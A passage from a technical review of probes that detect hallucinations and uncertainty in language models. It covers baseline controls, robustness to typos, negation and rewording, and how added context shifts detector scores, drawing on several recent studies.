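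An invalid conclusion might look odd even without its premises, so the researchers removed the premises and trained a new probe, which scored 0.817. When they substituted premises from another problem, the score was 0.828. Much of the original 0.96 could therefore come from the conclusion alone, but the results varied greatly with the type of edit. For negated conclusions, the probe without premises still reached 0.933, probably because negated sentences sound less plausible. When the edit swapped the roles of two things in the sentence but kept the same words, the score was 0.592 without premises and 0.915 with them, so telling those conclusions apart does seem to require the premises.

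A third experiment removed plausibility as a cue. The model read a route across a grid, such as "move 3 units left; move 2 units up", and a claimed final position. Every false position was the true end of some other route, so the position alone could not separate true claims from false ones, and a probe without the route scored exactly 0.500. The full probe scored 0.704 on routes of two or three steps and 0.581 on longer routes, which the model apparently could not follow. The 0.704 is lower than the scores usually reported for probes, but it is better evidence than most of them because the design leaves few other explanations.

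Even then, much of the information may be available without reading hidden states. In the logic task, the difference between Qwen3-0.6B's scores for YES and NO as the next word separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.887. The model always answered YES because its score for YES was always higher, but the gap tended to be smaller when the conclusion was invalid. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the same difference had an AUROC of 0.980, compared with 0.989 for the probe.

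Magata and Shimomura (2026), in *Do RAG Hallucination Probes Need the Context?*, apply the same control to answers that should rest on a supplied document. They give a model the answer alone, the question and answer, or the document, question and answer together. On PHANTOM, a set of financial questions about long documents, a probe with the full input scored 0.97. This is the area under the precision–recall curve, a ranking measure on which guessing scores the share of positive cases. The answer alone accounted for 80.6% of the gain over that baseline:

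(score with answer alone − baseline) / (score with full input − baseline) = 0.806

For example, if half the answers were hallucinated, the baseline would be 0.50 and the answer alone would score about 0.88. The document and question would add the remaining 0.09.

The result depends on who wrote the wrong answers. When Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote them on request, the answer alone worked almost as well as the full input. On TruthfulQA, where people wrote the answers, the answer alone worked much less well, and adding the question helped modestly. Magata and Shimomura also shuffled the labels and replaced the answers with hashes (meaningless strings of characters). These checks indicate that the signal comes from the natural wording of the answers, not from a simple error in the experiment.

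The control suits some tasks better than others. "Hungerford is in Germany" is false whether or not a question precedes it, so a probe can legitimately detect the error from the sentence alone. By contrast, whether a figure in an answer about a company's accounts is correct depends on a document that the shortened input leaves out. The control also uses a new probe, trained on the shortened input. That probe's score shows how much information the remaining text contains, but the original probe may still have used the document.

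### A probe on the input embeddings

The vectors that enter a model's first layer, called input embeddings or layer 0, each depend on a single token. Averaging them over a question discards word order, so a probe on the average works much like a classifier that counts words. This probe is a convenient baseline because the researcher can keep the same probe type and training method and change only the layer.

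*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) re-examined claims that language models can report on their own hidden states. In one earlier experiment, researchers sorted sentences into two groups by their hidden states, showed a model some labelled examples, and found that it could label new sentences correctly. Probes on the averaged input embeddings matched or exceeded the model's accuracy with the same number of examples, so the words were enough to predict the labels.

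In another experiment, the labels recorded how strongly a model held to a known fact when the prompt contradicted it. A probe given only the embeddings of two names, such as "France" and "Rome", chose the right one of three categories 57% of the time, compared with 48% for Gemma 3 27B in the original study. Although these labels concern the model's internal state rather than the correctness of an answer, the same caution applies to probes that predict semantic entropy, because a label computed from ten sampled answers may still be predictable from the words of the question.

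This control can be meaningless if the probe reads the last token of the prompt. In a chat model, that token is usually a fixed marker that opens the model's turn. Its input embedding is the same for every question, so a probe on it cannot beat chance. Aijaz and colleagues report a layer-0 AUROC of about 0.5 at the last prompt token, and Villuri and colleagues report 0.500 for their larger models. Both results probably follow from the fixed token, so they do little to rule out a detector that reads only the visible text. Averaging the input embeddings over the question's tokens would give a meaningful test, because that average varies between questions.

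Outperforming the input embeddings is also a weak test. The embeddings contain no word order or sentence meaning, so a later layer may do better because it represents grammar, topic or prompt layout. In the logic experiment, the probe's AUROC at the answer token was at most 0.60 through layer 4 and about 0.95 by layer 16. This rise shows that the model had to compute something, but it does not by itself show that the model computed a judgement about validity, because some surface features, such as literary style, are also easiest to read in later layers.

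### A probe on another model's hidden states

Word counts capture little of a question's content. A second language model, B, captures much more, and it has no access to what the first model, A, has learned. If a probe on B's hidden states predicts A's mistakes as well as a probe on A's own hidden states, then A's hidden states provide no special information about A.

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Masked by Consensus*, using probes that read only the question. On ordinary test sets, a model's own hidden states had no advantage. The researchers suspected this was because different models tend to get the same questions right. If models A and B are both right or both wrong on 90% of questions, a perfect predictor of B's correctness would also be right about A 90% of the time. Private information about A could help only with the other 10%.

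They therefore tested the probes on questions where the models gave conflicting answers. On factual questions, the model's own hidden states now consistently did better, and their advantage grew from the early to middle layers onwards. On mathematics questions, they had no advantage at any layer. Recalling a fact depends on what a particular model has learned, whereas any competent reader may be able to tell how hard a calculation is.

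Data from Aijaz and colleagues show that models from different families can lack many of the same facts. For pairs of such models, the facts that neither knew made up 75 to 91% of the facts that at least one did not know. The facts that both knew made up only 16 to 61% of those that at least one knew. A list of the facts one model did not know could therefore identify facts another did not know with a precision of 76 to 99%. This precision was high mostly because every model failed on at least two-thirds of the questions in each language. Labelling every question as unknown would have been only 4 to 22 percentage points less precise.

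The two models' probes may match because both models know enough to recognise a hard question, so a match does not show that either probe relies on surface features. In the logic experiment, a probe on another model, Phi-3.5, scored 0.990 on the same conclusions, better than the probe on Qwen3-0.6B itself. This is unsurprising, since any capable model can work out from the text whether a conclusion follows from its premises. The observers in *Grounding Probes* succeed for the same reason. A detector that checks answers against a document can therefore use another model's hidden states. The control matters for the narrower claim that a probe reveals what a particular model knows.

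### When a baseline matches the probe

If a length-only predictor and a probe both have an AUROC of 0.80, they put the same share of pairs in the right order, but not necessarily the same pairs. Equal AUROCs therefore don't show that the probe measures length. Hussain and Kantarcioglu draw this kind of conclusion when they flag any method that scores within 0.05 of their text score.

Combining the predictors helps to tell. Suppose both scores are normally distributed among right answers and among wrong ones, with the same variance, and have a correlation of ρ within each group. The best combination of the two then has an AUROC of

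Φ(d / √(1 + ρ))

where d is the distance between the averages of the two groups in standard deviations, which is 1.19 for an AUROC of 0.80. If the scores are identical apart from scale, ρ is 1 and the combination stays at 0.80. If ρ is 0.5, it reaches 0.83, and if the scores are unrelated within each group, it reaches 0.88.

Results differ on whether hidden states add useful information to the visible text. Villuri and colleagues saw no improvement when they added hidden states to the ten visible features, so their probe apparently had no useful information beyond what was visible. In *Grounding Probes*, the probe scored 0.894 and a separate classifier trained to mark unsupported passages in the text scored 0.864. Averaging the two detectors' outputs raised the score to 0.924, so they evidently detect partly different errors.

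Even when combining the probe with the baseline gains nothing, the two may be flagging the same answers for different reasons. Suppose a model breaks off halfway through an argument. A visible feature records that the last sentence is unfinished, while a probe might detect from the hidden states that the model has not reached a conclusion. Both flag such answers, so combining them doesn't help. But only the probe would flag an answer that ends neatly without proving anything. To tell the two apart, a researcher needs examples where their predictions differ, such as polished wrong answers and clumsy right ones. The arithmetic test for lie detectors used such examples, since the wrong answer was the one that followed the formatting instruction. Villuri and colleagues therefore don't claim that the hidden states in their writing task held nothing beyond the visible text, only that the usual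 kind of experiment can't show that they did.

Beating a baseline is not conclusive either, because the probe may rely on a feature that the baseline lacks. For example, a subject's Wikipedia page views predict one kind of error almost as well as the probe that Cheang and colleagues tested, and a baseline using length and word counts would not have revealed this.

How a detector reaches its score matters only when the inputs differ from the test set. On similar data, a word count that does as well as a probe is just as useful and takes less compute. On different data, a detector that relies on the form of an answer will fail when a model learns to write its errors in complete sentences, and one that relies on the form of a question can fail when a user rephrases it.

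## Rewording and typos: is the probe or the representation at fault?

Azaria and Mitchell's classifier gave a true sentence a lower score when they misspelt Kevin Durant's name. The hidden state may still have held information about whether the sentence was true, but in a form absent from the classifier's training data. Alternatively, the language model may have processed the misspelt sentence less well, so that its hidden state held less of this information. A better probe would help in the first case, but no probe can recover information that the model never computed.

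Two tests help distinguish these explanations. In a transfer test, researchers train a probe on clean text and test it on perturbed text. In a retraining test, they train a new probe on perturbed text and test it on more text of the same kind. If the AUROC falls in the transfer test but not in the retraining test, the original probe was at fault. If it falls in both, the information has probably become harder to read.

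In an invented example, the mean hidden states of right and wrong answers are 2 units apart along one direction, and each group has a variance of 1 in every direction. A probe that reads along that direction has an AUROC of Φ(2/√2), or 0.921, before any perturbation.

| Effect of the perturbation | Probe trained on clean text | Probe retrained on perturbed text |
|---|---|---|
| Moves every hidden state by the same amount | 0.921 | 0.921 |
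| Turns the direction of the difference by 60° | 0.760 | 0.921 |
| Halves the difference | 0.760 | 0.760 |

After a turn of 60°, the original probe measures a difference of only 2 × cos 60° = 1 unit, so its AUROC falls to Φ(1/√2) ≈ 0.760. Halving the difference without any turn lowers its AUROC to the same value, so the transfer test can't distinguish the two cases. After a turn of more than 90°, the original probe's AUROC would be below 0.5, although a new probe would still reach 0.921. As with padding, shifting every hidden state equally leaves AUROC unchanged but can make a fixed threshold unusable.

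A retraining test can also mislead if the new probe has too few examples, reads the wrong layer or is too simple. Bhandari and colleagues found that simplicity can matter on unfamiliar datasets. On Gemma-2-2b-it, their small neural network had an AUROC of 0.65 on PopQA, compared with 0.56 for the best linear probe. They then kept only the 32 directions, out of 2,304, in which the training hidden states varied most. The network retained 82% of its advantage over chance on TriviaQA but only 26% on PopQA, so directions that matter little on familiar questions can matter a lot on unfamiliar ones. Probes trained only on TriviaQA beat chance on both other datasets for all three models, so Bhandari and colleagues reject the idea that the models lack a transferable signal. However, they tested different questions, not rewordings of the same ones.

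### Truth probes on noisy text

Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, ran a retraining test with more than 2,000 probes. They used ten models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, OLMo and OLMo-2 families. The models read true and false statements from four datasets. Some statements came from True-False, Azaria and Mitchell's collection of simple sentences. The researchers made the rest by joining each question to a right or wrong answer. The questions came from MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions on many subjects), OpenBookQA (which needs some reasoning) and TruthfulQA.

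The researchers added one to five typos to each statement, or inserted a stray punctuation mark every 25, 20, 15, 10 or 5 characters. They also rearranged sentences into Yoda's word order, as in "Much to learn, you still have", and machine-translated statements into French and Spanish. Finally, they negated statements, which reverses their truth value.

They compared three methods. A linear probe and a small neural network each read the hidden state at the statement's last token. The third, from Kadavath and colleagues, uses only the model's output. Its prompt contains six examples and the question of whether the new statement is (A) correct or (B) incorrect, and the score is the probability of A divided by the combined probability of A and B.

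To measure how unfamiliar each version of a dataset was, Haller and colleagues used the model's perplexity:

PPL = exp(−(1/N) Σ log P(u_i | u_1, …, u_(i−1)))

Here u_i is the i-th of N tokens, and P is the probability the model gave it after reading the earlier ones. If every token gets a probability of 1/10, the perplexity is 10. Noisy text is harder to predict, so its perplexity is higher. The researchers could check this measure on an OLMo model because its training data are public. Versions of the dataset with higher perplexity tended to contain phrases that are rarer in the training data (correlation −0.69).

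The paper then plots AUROC against average perplexity, with one point for each version of a dataset, and measures robustness by the slope of a straight line through the points. A flat line means noise does no harm, while a steep downward line means AUROC falls quickly as the text becomes less familiar.

On the original True-False statements, all three methods had an AUROC of at least 0.96 for Llama 3.1 8B. The slopes were −0.43 for the linear probe, −0.46 for the neural network and −0.64 for the output-based method. (The paper's appendix swaps the first two values, but the difference is immaterial given standard errors of 0.07 and 0.08.) The neural network, a more flexible probe, therefore didn't recover what the linear probe lost. The output-based method uses no trained probe, yet its performance fell even faster, which fits the view that noise damages the model's own processing.

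### Is the information really lost?

Haller and colleagues conclude that models' knowledge is shallow and depends on how closely a statement resembles their training data. Comparing models makes this conclusion less certain. The table shows slopes on True-False, using figures from the appendix.

| Model | Neural network on hidden states | Output-based method |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 4B | −0.07 | −0.08 |
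| Gemma-3 12B | −0.17 | −0.19 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.43 | −0.64 |
| OLMo-2 13B | −0.62 | −0.70 |
| OLMo 7B Instruct | −1.37 | −0.54 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −1.53 | −0.37 |

For Llama 3.1 70B, the probe's slope is four times as steep as the output-based method's, and it is also steeper on the other three datasets. The model computes its choice between A and B from its hidden states. If noise had removed the information about truth from them, the output-based method's AUROC should have fallen at least as steeply, unless it was much lower to begin with. The retrained probe therefore probably failed to pick up some information that was still there. One possible reason is that each of this model's hidden states has 8,192 numbers, while True-False has only about 6,000 statements.

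The choice of layer may also have put the probes at a disadvantage. Haller and colleagues picked the best layer on clean text and used it for every perturbed version. But models seem to repair typos at many depths. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) describes an attention head in layer 5 of Gemma 2 9B that repairs typos using related words, and another in layer 30 that uses the neighbouring text. If repairs continue that late, the best layer for text with typos may be later than the best layer for clean text.

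Which token the probe reads also matters. David, Fomin and LeVi (2026), in *Latent Undertow*, found that a typo moves the hidden state most at the affected token and much less at later ones, which can weaken a probe that reads only one position. Haller and colleagues read only the last token, and their text had a stray mark every five characters, so there was always a mark near that token. A probe that read other tokens might have found more signal.

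At the other end of the table, Gemma-3 4B shows no clear decline on any of the four datasets, and its slope on MMLU is positive, at 0.29 with a standard error of 0.29. The model may be robust, but the probe could also have done so badly on clean text that it had little room to get worse. Haller and colleagues left Llama 3.2 1B out of their comparison of model sizes for this reason, as its AUROC on clean text was only 0.59. The linear probes on Gemma-3 4B have slopes of 0.00 with standard errors of 0.00 on all four datasets. A probe with an AUROC that was always 0.5 would give the same result, so these probes may have failed to train.

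### Problems with the slopes

The slopes are hard to compare across datasets. For MMLU, with Llama 3.1 8B and the neural network, the paper gives a slope of −1.76 for a subset of 11 subjects and elsewhere gives −0.53, apparently for all 57. Three of the 11 are history subjects with very long texts, and each has a slope of about −2. The individual subjects' slopes average −1.06 over the 11 and −0.79 over all 57, so the choice of subjects explains only part of the gap between the two figures.

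The unit of the slopes is also unclear. Haller and colleagues call them standardised, but a standardised slope with a single predictor equals the correlation, which can't be lower than −1, and several of their slopes are lower, down to −5.30 for Llama 3.1 70B on MMLU. If the slopes are changes per unit of perplexity, a steep slope may partly reflect a narrow range of perplexities. Five typos hardly raise the perplexity of a long history passage, so even a small loss of AUROC would produce a steep slope. The same could be true of a large model, which predicts most text well. Comparisons between methods on the same model and dataset avoid this problem because the methods share the same perplexities.

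This also weakens one of the paper's more surprising claims, that models don't represent familiar subjects more robustly. US history has a low average perplexity of 6.3 and a steep slope of −1.80, while electrical engineering has an average perplexity of 19.3 and a slope of −0.20. But the history texts are about ten times as long. The electrical engineering probe also started at an AUROC of 0.64, so it had little room to fall before reaching chance level, 0.5.

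Translation shows most clearly that unfamiliarity, at least as measured by perplexity, can't fully explain the drop in AUROC. Translating True-False into French and Spanish did not measurably raise the perplexity for Llama 3.1 8B, yet it lowered the AUROC more than the other perturbations did for a given change in perplexity. The translation software may have introduced errors, or the model may know fewer facts in those languages. The model may also be able to judge a French sentence as well as an English one, but at a layer the probe didn't read.

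### Truth is not the same as knowledge

The labels in these experiments record whether a statement is true, not whether the model knows it. Haller and colleagues partly address this by repeating the MMLU test on only the questions that Llama 3.1 8B had answered correctly. The AUROC was higher on these questions, but it fell at least as steeply. The slope was −0.67 for the neural network and for the output-based method, compared with −0.53 and −0.59 respectively on all the questions. The decline was therefore not confined to facts the model never knew.

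However, the model had answered only the clean versions of those questions. Yu and colleagues showed that even faithful paraphrases can turn right answers into wrong ones, so the researchers would have had to mark the answers again after each perturbation. Heavy noise may well stop a model from making sense of a question. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* found that typos lowered the score of Llama 3.2 1B on one test from 1.00 to 0.69. Also switching off neurons that respond to typos lowered it to 0.46, compared with 0.61 for random neurons. Those neurons do more than repair typos, because switching them off also lowered the score on clean text to 0.73, compared with 0.91 for random neurons.

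An uncertainty detector's score should change when typos cause the model to make errors, but a truth probe's score should not, because typos don't change whether a statement is true. Suppose noise lowers a model's accuracy from 90% to 60%, and a truth probe's AUROC falls from 0.96 to 0.75. An uncertainty detector on the same model might still rank right answers above wrong ones as well as before, and its average score might fall to 0.6, matching the new accuracy. The results from Haller and colleagues are therefore a reason for caution about probes trained to detect truth, but only indirect evidence about uncertainty detectors.

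### Negation

In the retraining test with Llama 3.1 8B on True-False, both probes did as well on negated statements as on the originals, although the output-based method did worse. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, had found that negation harmed a probe in a transfer test. They rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's classifier for LLaMA 30B and trained it on sentences that almost never contained negation. It correctly labelled 81 to 83% of scientific facts, depending on the layer, but its accuracy on negated versions, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", was 37 to 41%, worse than guessing.

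A typo should not change a truth probe's score, but negation should reverse it. A probe that ignored the word "not" would have classified only 17 to 19% of the negated facts correctly, and one that labeled every negated sentence false would have classified half of them correctly. The probes' actual accuracy lies between these values, so they probably ignored "not" in some sentences and labeled others false because they were negated.

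Haller and colleagues blame the trained probe for this failure, since their own probes had no trouble with negated statements. But their test is easier than it looks, because when every statement in a dataset is negated, a probe can detect whether the statement would be true without "not" and output the opposite. It can do this without a signal for the truth of the negated sentence itself. This method fails when the dataset mixes negated sentences with ordinary ones.

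Levinstein and Herrmann tried something close to such a mixture. They added the ordinary versions of the test sentences to the training data, along with 550 labelled negated sentences about companies. Accuracy on the negated facts rose only to between 53 and 60%, so adding some negated examples wasn't enough to repair the probe. A better probe may still be possible. *Truth is Universal* discusses the same failure and reports a classifier that distinguishes simple true and false statements with 94% accuracy.

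Levinstein and Herrmann argue that labelled data will always allow this kind of mistake. To train a probe, researchers need sentences they can label with confidence, and those sentences tend to share other properties. A probe might detect whether a sentence is "true and contains no negation", whether it is true and written in the style of Wikipedia, or whether most people believe it. On the original datasets, detecting any of these would give almost the same results as detecting truth.

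Contrast-consistent search, which trains a probe without labels, learned to detect negation rather than truth when applied to pairs of sentences with and without "not". At the last layer, the probe gave ordinary sentences an average score of 0.97 and negated ones 0.04, although only about half of the ordinary sentences were true. Its accuracy was 55%.

### Paraphrases

Tests with typos and Yoda's word order provide little evidence about what happens when someone asks the same question in different, natural words. Haller and colleagues did not test natural paraphrases, because it is hard to generate many that keep the meaning and are still unfamiliar to the model. Two transfer tests on TruthfulQA come closer to testing natural rewording, but their results seem to conflict.

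In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), a probe on Qwen2-7B learned to separate right answers from wrong ones in their original wording. It had an AUROC of 0.926 on reworded answers to questions absent from training. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026), a direction for honesty had an AUROC of at least 0.9997 on the original questions but only 0.52 to 0.59 on reworded ones. Scores on the reworded questions were low in five models of different designs.

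Wording probably explains less of the low scores than it appears to. The reworded questions were also new questions, so the direction may have failed because of their content. The amount of rewording also made almost no difference. For Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC was 0.587 when the researchers replaced individual words, 0.593 when they restructured the sentence and 0.579 when they translated it into another language and back. If wording were the main cause, heavier rewording should have lowered the scores more. Testing the same new questions in their original wording would show how much of the drop comes from the questions themselves. These models were also unusual because the researchers had fine-tuned them on wrong answers.

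The high score in *The Confidence Manifold* calls for caution for a different reason. The paraphrases came from fixed templates, which probably left most of each answer's words in place. Right and wrong answers in TruthfulQA are worded somewhat differently, so a probe that relied on these words could also have scored well. The experiment shows that standard phrases around an answer need not disturb a probe. The rewording accounts for about 5% of the variation in the hidden-state directions that separate right answers from wrong ones.

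An uncertainty detector needs to predict whether the model's own answer to a reworded question will be right, and neither experiment measures this. A suitable experiment would involve rewording the questions naturally, marking the model's new answers, and then running both a transfer test and a retraining test.

### Decisions that change after a typo

Zhao, Köksal and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Know What LLMs Don't Know?*, measured how often a detector's decision to accept or reject a question stays the same after a small change to the prompt. They tested six methods on 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU. One was a classifier trained on hidden states. It accepts a question if it predicts that the model knows the answer and otherwise rejects it.

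The researchers altered the prompts by inserting extra spaces, by adding, deleting or swapping a letter in one word of the question, by shuffling the answer options, or by placing a simple worked example, such as "What is 2+2?", before the question. The table shows how often the hidden-state classifier made the same decision before and after each change.

| Change to the prompt | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | OLMo-2-7B |
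|---|---|---|---|
| Extra spaces | 80% | 75% | 78% |
| A typo | 80% | 77% | 78% |
| Shuffled options | 81% | 86% | 61% |
| A worked example | 56% | 59% | 63% |

A typo or some extra spaces therefore reversed between a fifth and a quarter of the decisions. Mistral-7B's 80% agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because the published figures imply that the classifier accepted roughly 30% of the questions. Two unrelated classifiers that each accepted 30% would agree on 58% of questions by chance (0.3² + 0.7²). Of the questions the classifier accepted at least once, with or without the extra spaces, it accepted only 49% both times.

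Some of these reversals could be justified, because the model's answer may have changed too. But answers changed less often than decisions. Among questions the classifier accepted both times, Mistral-7B gave the same answer to 95% after extra spaces and 92% after a typo. If its answers to the remaining questions were about as stable, most of the reversed decisions happened without a change of answer. The model's confidence could still have changed in those cases.

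The results for shuffled options are harder to interpret. After shuffling, OLMo-2-7B apparently repeated its answer on only 13% of the questions accepted both times, and Llama-3.1-70B on 17%. A 70-billion-parameter model is unlikely to change its answers so often, especially as extra spaces left 91% of them unchanged. The comparison for these models probably matched the letters A to D, which shuffling reassigns, instead of the answers themselves.

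The usual summary scores can stay nearly the same while many individual decisions change. Zhao and colleagues computed an F1 score for rejections, which combines the share of rejections that were justified with the share of unknown questions that the classifier rejected. For Mistral-7B, it was 0.64 on the original prompts and averaged 0.68 after extra spaces, typos and shuffling. The score rose slightly even though about a fifth of the decisions had changed, because harmful and helpful reversals cancelled out. Adding a worked example lowered it to 0.45.

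A high rate of repeated decisions can be just as misleading. On HellaSwag, a set of questions about everyday situations, the classifier for Mistral-7B rejected almost everything, so at least 97% of its decisions stayed the same after extra spaces were added. But of the few questions it accepted in either version, it accepted only 14% in both. Decisions were not reliably more consistent for larger models. On MMLU, 67% of decisions stayed the same after extra spaces were added for the 1-billion-parameter Llama model, 86% for the 3-billion, 75% for the 8-billion and 86% for the 70-billion.

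Zhao and colleagues attribute these inconsistencies to the detection methods rather than the models. They may be right, but some of the reversals may come from how they fitted the methods. The thresholds fitted to the model's stated confidence ranged from 0.01 to 0.98, which suggests that they chose a new threshold for each version of the prompts. If they also refitted the hidden-state classifier each time, its decisions could have changed even if the hidden states had not. Two classifiers trained on the same prompts from different random starting points would also disagree on some questions, and their rate of disagreement would be the right baseline for the reversals.

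### Formatting changes that did little harm

Tamoyan, Dutta and Gurevych (2025) came to a more favourable conclusion in *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models*. They gave Gemma 2 2B unfinished statements about films, songs, cities and football players, such as "The director of the movie Inception is". A linear probe on the last token predicted whether the model would recall the fact. To test transfer, they trained the probe on plain statements and tested it on modified ones.

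| Change to the statement | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.820 | 0.896 |
| Single quotation marks around the name | 0.802 | 0.882 |
| Double quotation marks around the name | 0.797 | 0.877 |
| An unrelated sentence first | 0.791 | 0.871 |
| The same fact as a question first | 0.756 | 0.856 |
| Examples about other subjects first | 0.753 | 0.845 |
| Examples about the same subject first | 0.650 | 0.771 |

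Guessing would be right about 51% of the time. Quotation marks lowered the probe's accuracy by only about two percentage points, and an unrelated sentence lowered it by three. Repeating the request as a question lowered it by six, and examples about the same subject lowered it by 17.

The threshold explains part of the larger losses. If the scores for known and forgotten facts follow normal distributions with the same spread, the best threshold would give an accuracy of about 0.70 at an AUROC of 0.771. The probe's accuracy was 0.650, so about five of the 17 lost points could be due to a threshold that no longer suited the scores. The rest of the loss comes from the probe ranking known and forgotten facts less accurately.

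These results contradict those of Zhao and colleagues less directly than they seem to. A fall in accuracy from 0.820 to 0.802 is compatible with reversing anywhere from 2% to 38% of the probe's decisions. At the upper end, nearly 20% would go from right to wrong and 18% from wrong to right. Similarly, the stable F1 score for Mistral-7B was compatible with reversing a fifth of the decisions.

Tamoyan and colleagues also gave their probe an easier task. They counted a fact as known if most of the right answer's tokens were among the model's 500 most probable predictions, and as forgotten if most were in the least probable 30% of the vocabulary. They left out the cases in between. Most hidden states in these two extreme groups probably lie far from the probe's boundary, so a small movement rarely changes the decision. Zhao and colleagues kept every question, including those the model was unsure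 about. A detector's scores for those questions are likely to be near the threshold, where a stray space can reverse the decision.

The extreme groups also don't correspond exactly to right and wrong answers. The model's vocabulary contains about 256,000 tokens, so a director's name could rank 400th and still count as known, although the model would not produce it. The signal that remained despite the quotation marks therefore separates facts the model has some trace of from facts it has almost no trace of. An uncertainty detector has a harder task because it must also distinguish the name the model ranks first from the one it ranks 400th.

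## What added context does to a detector's score

Adding one unrelated sentence before a statement did little harm to the probe that Tamoyan and colleagues trained. Everyday prompts often contain much more extra text, because users paste in emails, companies add standing instructions, and search tools add documents. Some of this text changes the model's chance of answering correctly and some does not, so a detector can't treat all of it the same way.

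The table shows three kinds of text that someone might put before "In which country is the city of Hungerford located?"

| Kind of text | Example | Model's chance of being right | Detector's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filler | "The library closes at six on Fridays." | Stays the same | Should stay the same |
| Helpful | "Hungerford is a market town in England." | Rises | Should rise |
| Misleading | "Hungerford is a market town in Germany." | Falls | Should fall |

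A detector that ignored everything except the question would do well in a test with filler but would be wrong about the other two prompts.

### Text that helps and text that misleads

In *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2025) compared answers to the same questions with no added text, with a correct passage and with a misleading one. The questions came from HotpotQA and Natural Questions, which include correct passages. GPT-4.1 mini wrote misleading versions of these passages for a sample of 3,000 questions. Three models with 7 to 12 billion parameters answered each question 15 times in each condition, and GPT-4.1 mini graded the answers. The share of right answers per question clustered near 1 with correct passages and near 0 with misleading ones.

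The researchers then estimated uncertainty from the model's logits, the raw scores it gives to possible next tokens before converting them to probabilities. Uncertainty fell, as it should, when a correct passage turned mostly wrong answers into mostly right ones. But it stayed the same or fell when a misleading passage turned mostly right answers into mostly wrong ones, although it should have risen. This effect was strongest in Gemma3-12B.

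The prompt partly explains this confidence. Every prompt that included a passage also included an instruction to answer only from the supplied sources. A model that repeats a false passage is following that instruction, and it may be confident about what the passage says but not that it is true. Users need to know whether the answer is true, so a detector should still lower the answer's score.

The uncertainty measure also has a weakness. For the K largest logits a₁ to a_K, it is

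EU = K / Σ(a_k + 1)

If the ten largest logits are all 19, EU is 10/200, or 0.05. Adding 20 to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged but halves EU to 0.025. Any passage that raised the logits in general would therefore make the model seem more certain. The experiment did not include an unrelated passage, which would have tested this.

Zhou and colleagues also trained probes on hidden states, and these probes usually detected wrong answers better than the output-based scores did. The researchers report those results for TruthfulQA, TriviaQA and mathematics questions, but not for the three context conditions. The context experiment therefore shows that misleading text can make one output-based measure fail, but not whether it can make a probe fail.

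Kossen and colleagues tested a hidden-state probe on Llama-2-7B, giving the model trivia questions with and without a passage that made the answer easy to find. The passage raised the model's accuracy from 26% to 78% and lowered its semantic entropy from 1.84 to 0.50. In natural logarithms, that is like going from about six equally common meanings among the sampled answers to fewer than two. The probe's estimated probability of high entropy was mostly around 0.9 without the passage and fell when the passage was added, even though the probe's training data contained no passages.

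Adding the passage lowered the probe's uncertainty score, as it should, but the same would have happened if any long passage lowered the score. Pairing each question with another question's passage would test for this.

Misleading text poses a separate problem for this kind of probe. If a false passage leads the model to name the same wrong country in all ten sampled answers, semantic entropy is zero, so a probe that predicted it perfectly would show no uncertainty about a wrong answer.

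### Text that is neutral only on average

Before using filler to test a detector, a researcher must check that the filler has no effect on the model. Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026) ran such a check on 26 models in *Is This Your Final Answer?*. They had GPT-4.1 write sentences that stay on a question's topic without giving away or contradicting the answer. For example, they put "An artist might release an EP during any year of their career" before a question about which EP the singer Rosalía released in 2019.

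The researchers used high-school statistics questions to check whether the added sentences affected the models' accuracy. Each model answered each question 30 times with added sentences and 30 times without. The differences in the number of right answers centred near zero for every model. They conclude that the sentences do not systematically help or mislead the models, but note that this does not prove each sentence is neutral.

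Added text can have large effects on individual questions even when its average effect is zero. Suppose it raises the chance of a right answer from 40% to 60% on half the questions and lowers it from 60% to 40% on the other half. If a detector's scores were accurate before the text was added and did not change afterward, they would be wrong by 20 percentage points on every question.

Wu and colleagues estimate whether an answer is right by measuring how much the model's answers change when neutral sentences come first. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, this method predicted correctness with an average AUROC of 0.823, compared with 0.792 for repeating the original prompt and checking agreement. They suggest that the sentences disturb answers more when the model does not know the fact. If so, a detector's score may reasonably change after neutral text when the model's knowledge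 is weak. The statistics questions may understate the effect of neutral text, since the method worked worst on them, with an AUROC of 0.597.

Two further examples show that harmless-looking text can affect an answer. In *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, Qwen2.5-7B answered "Joe Biden" when asked who the president of the United States was. After a supposedly neutral prompt to think about who won the 2024 election, it replied that it did not know. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) put the true sentence "Japan is in Asia" before a question about where Greece is located, which slightly raised the model's score for "Asia" as the answer. The false sentence "Japan is in Africa" raised the score for "Africa" much more. Neither sentence is about Greece, so text that is irrelevant to the question can still affect how the model scores possible answers.

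Checking whether a model's accuracy on a single question has changed takes many samples. If the model has an even chance of answering correctly, the difference in correct answers between two sets of 30 has a standard deviation of about 3.9, so a change of four could easily be luck. To detect a fall in accuracy from 60% to 50% four times out of five, at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher would need nearly 400 answers to each version of the question.

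### How filler can change a score

Even when filler leaves the model's answer alone, it can affect a detector through averaging, through the read position and through attention.

Averaging is the simplest case. Suppose a detector pools the hidden states of all the prompt's tokens before applying its weights. The question has 20 tokens whose values along the probe's direction average 1.0, and someone adds 180 filler tokens whose values average 0. The pooled value is

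(20 × 1.0 + 180 × 0) / 200 = 0.1

With no bias, the score falls from 0.73 to 0.52. The score for a question the model can't answer, whose average is −1.0, rises from 0.27 to 0.48. The two scores are now nearly equal, although the 20 informative hidden states may not have changed.

If the filler's values instead average 0.5, the two pooled values become 0.55 and 0.35, and the scores become 0.63 and 0.59. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector would accept both questions. The result depends on the filler's average value along the probe's direction, which may differ between a legal disclaimer and a friendly greeting.

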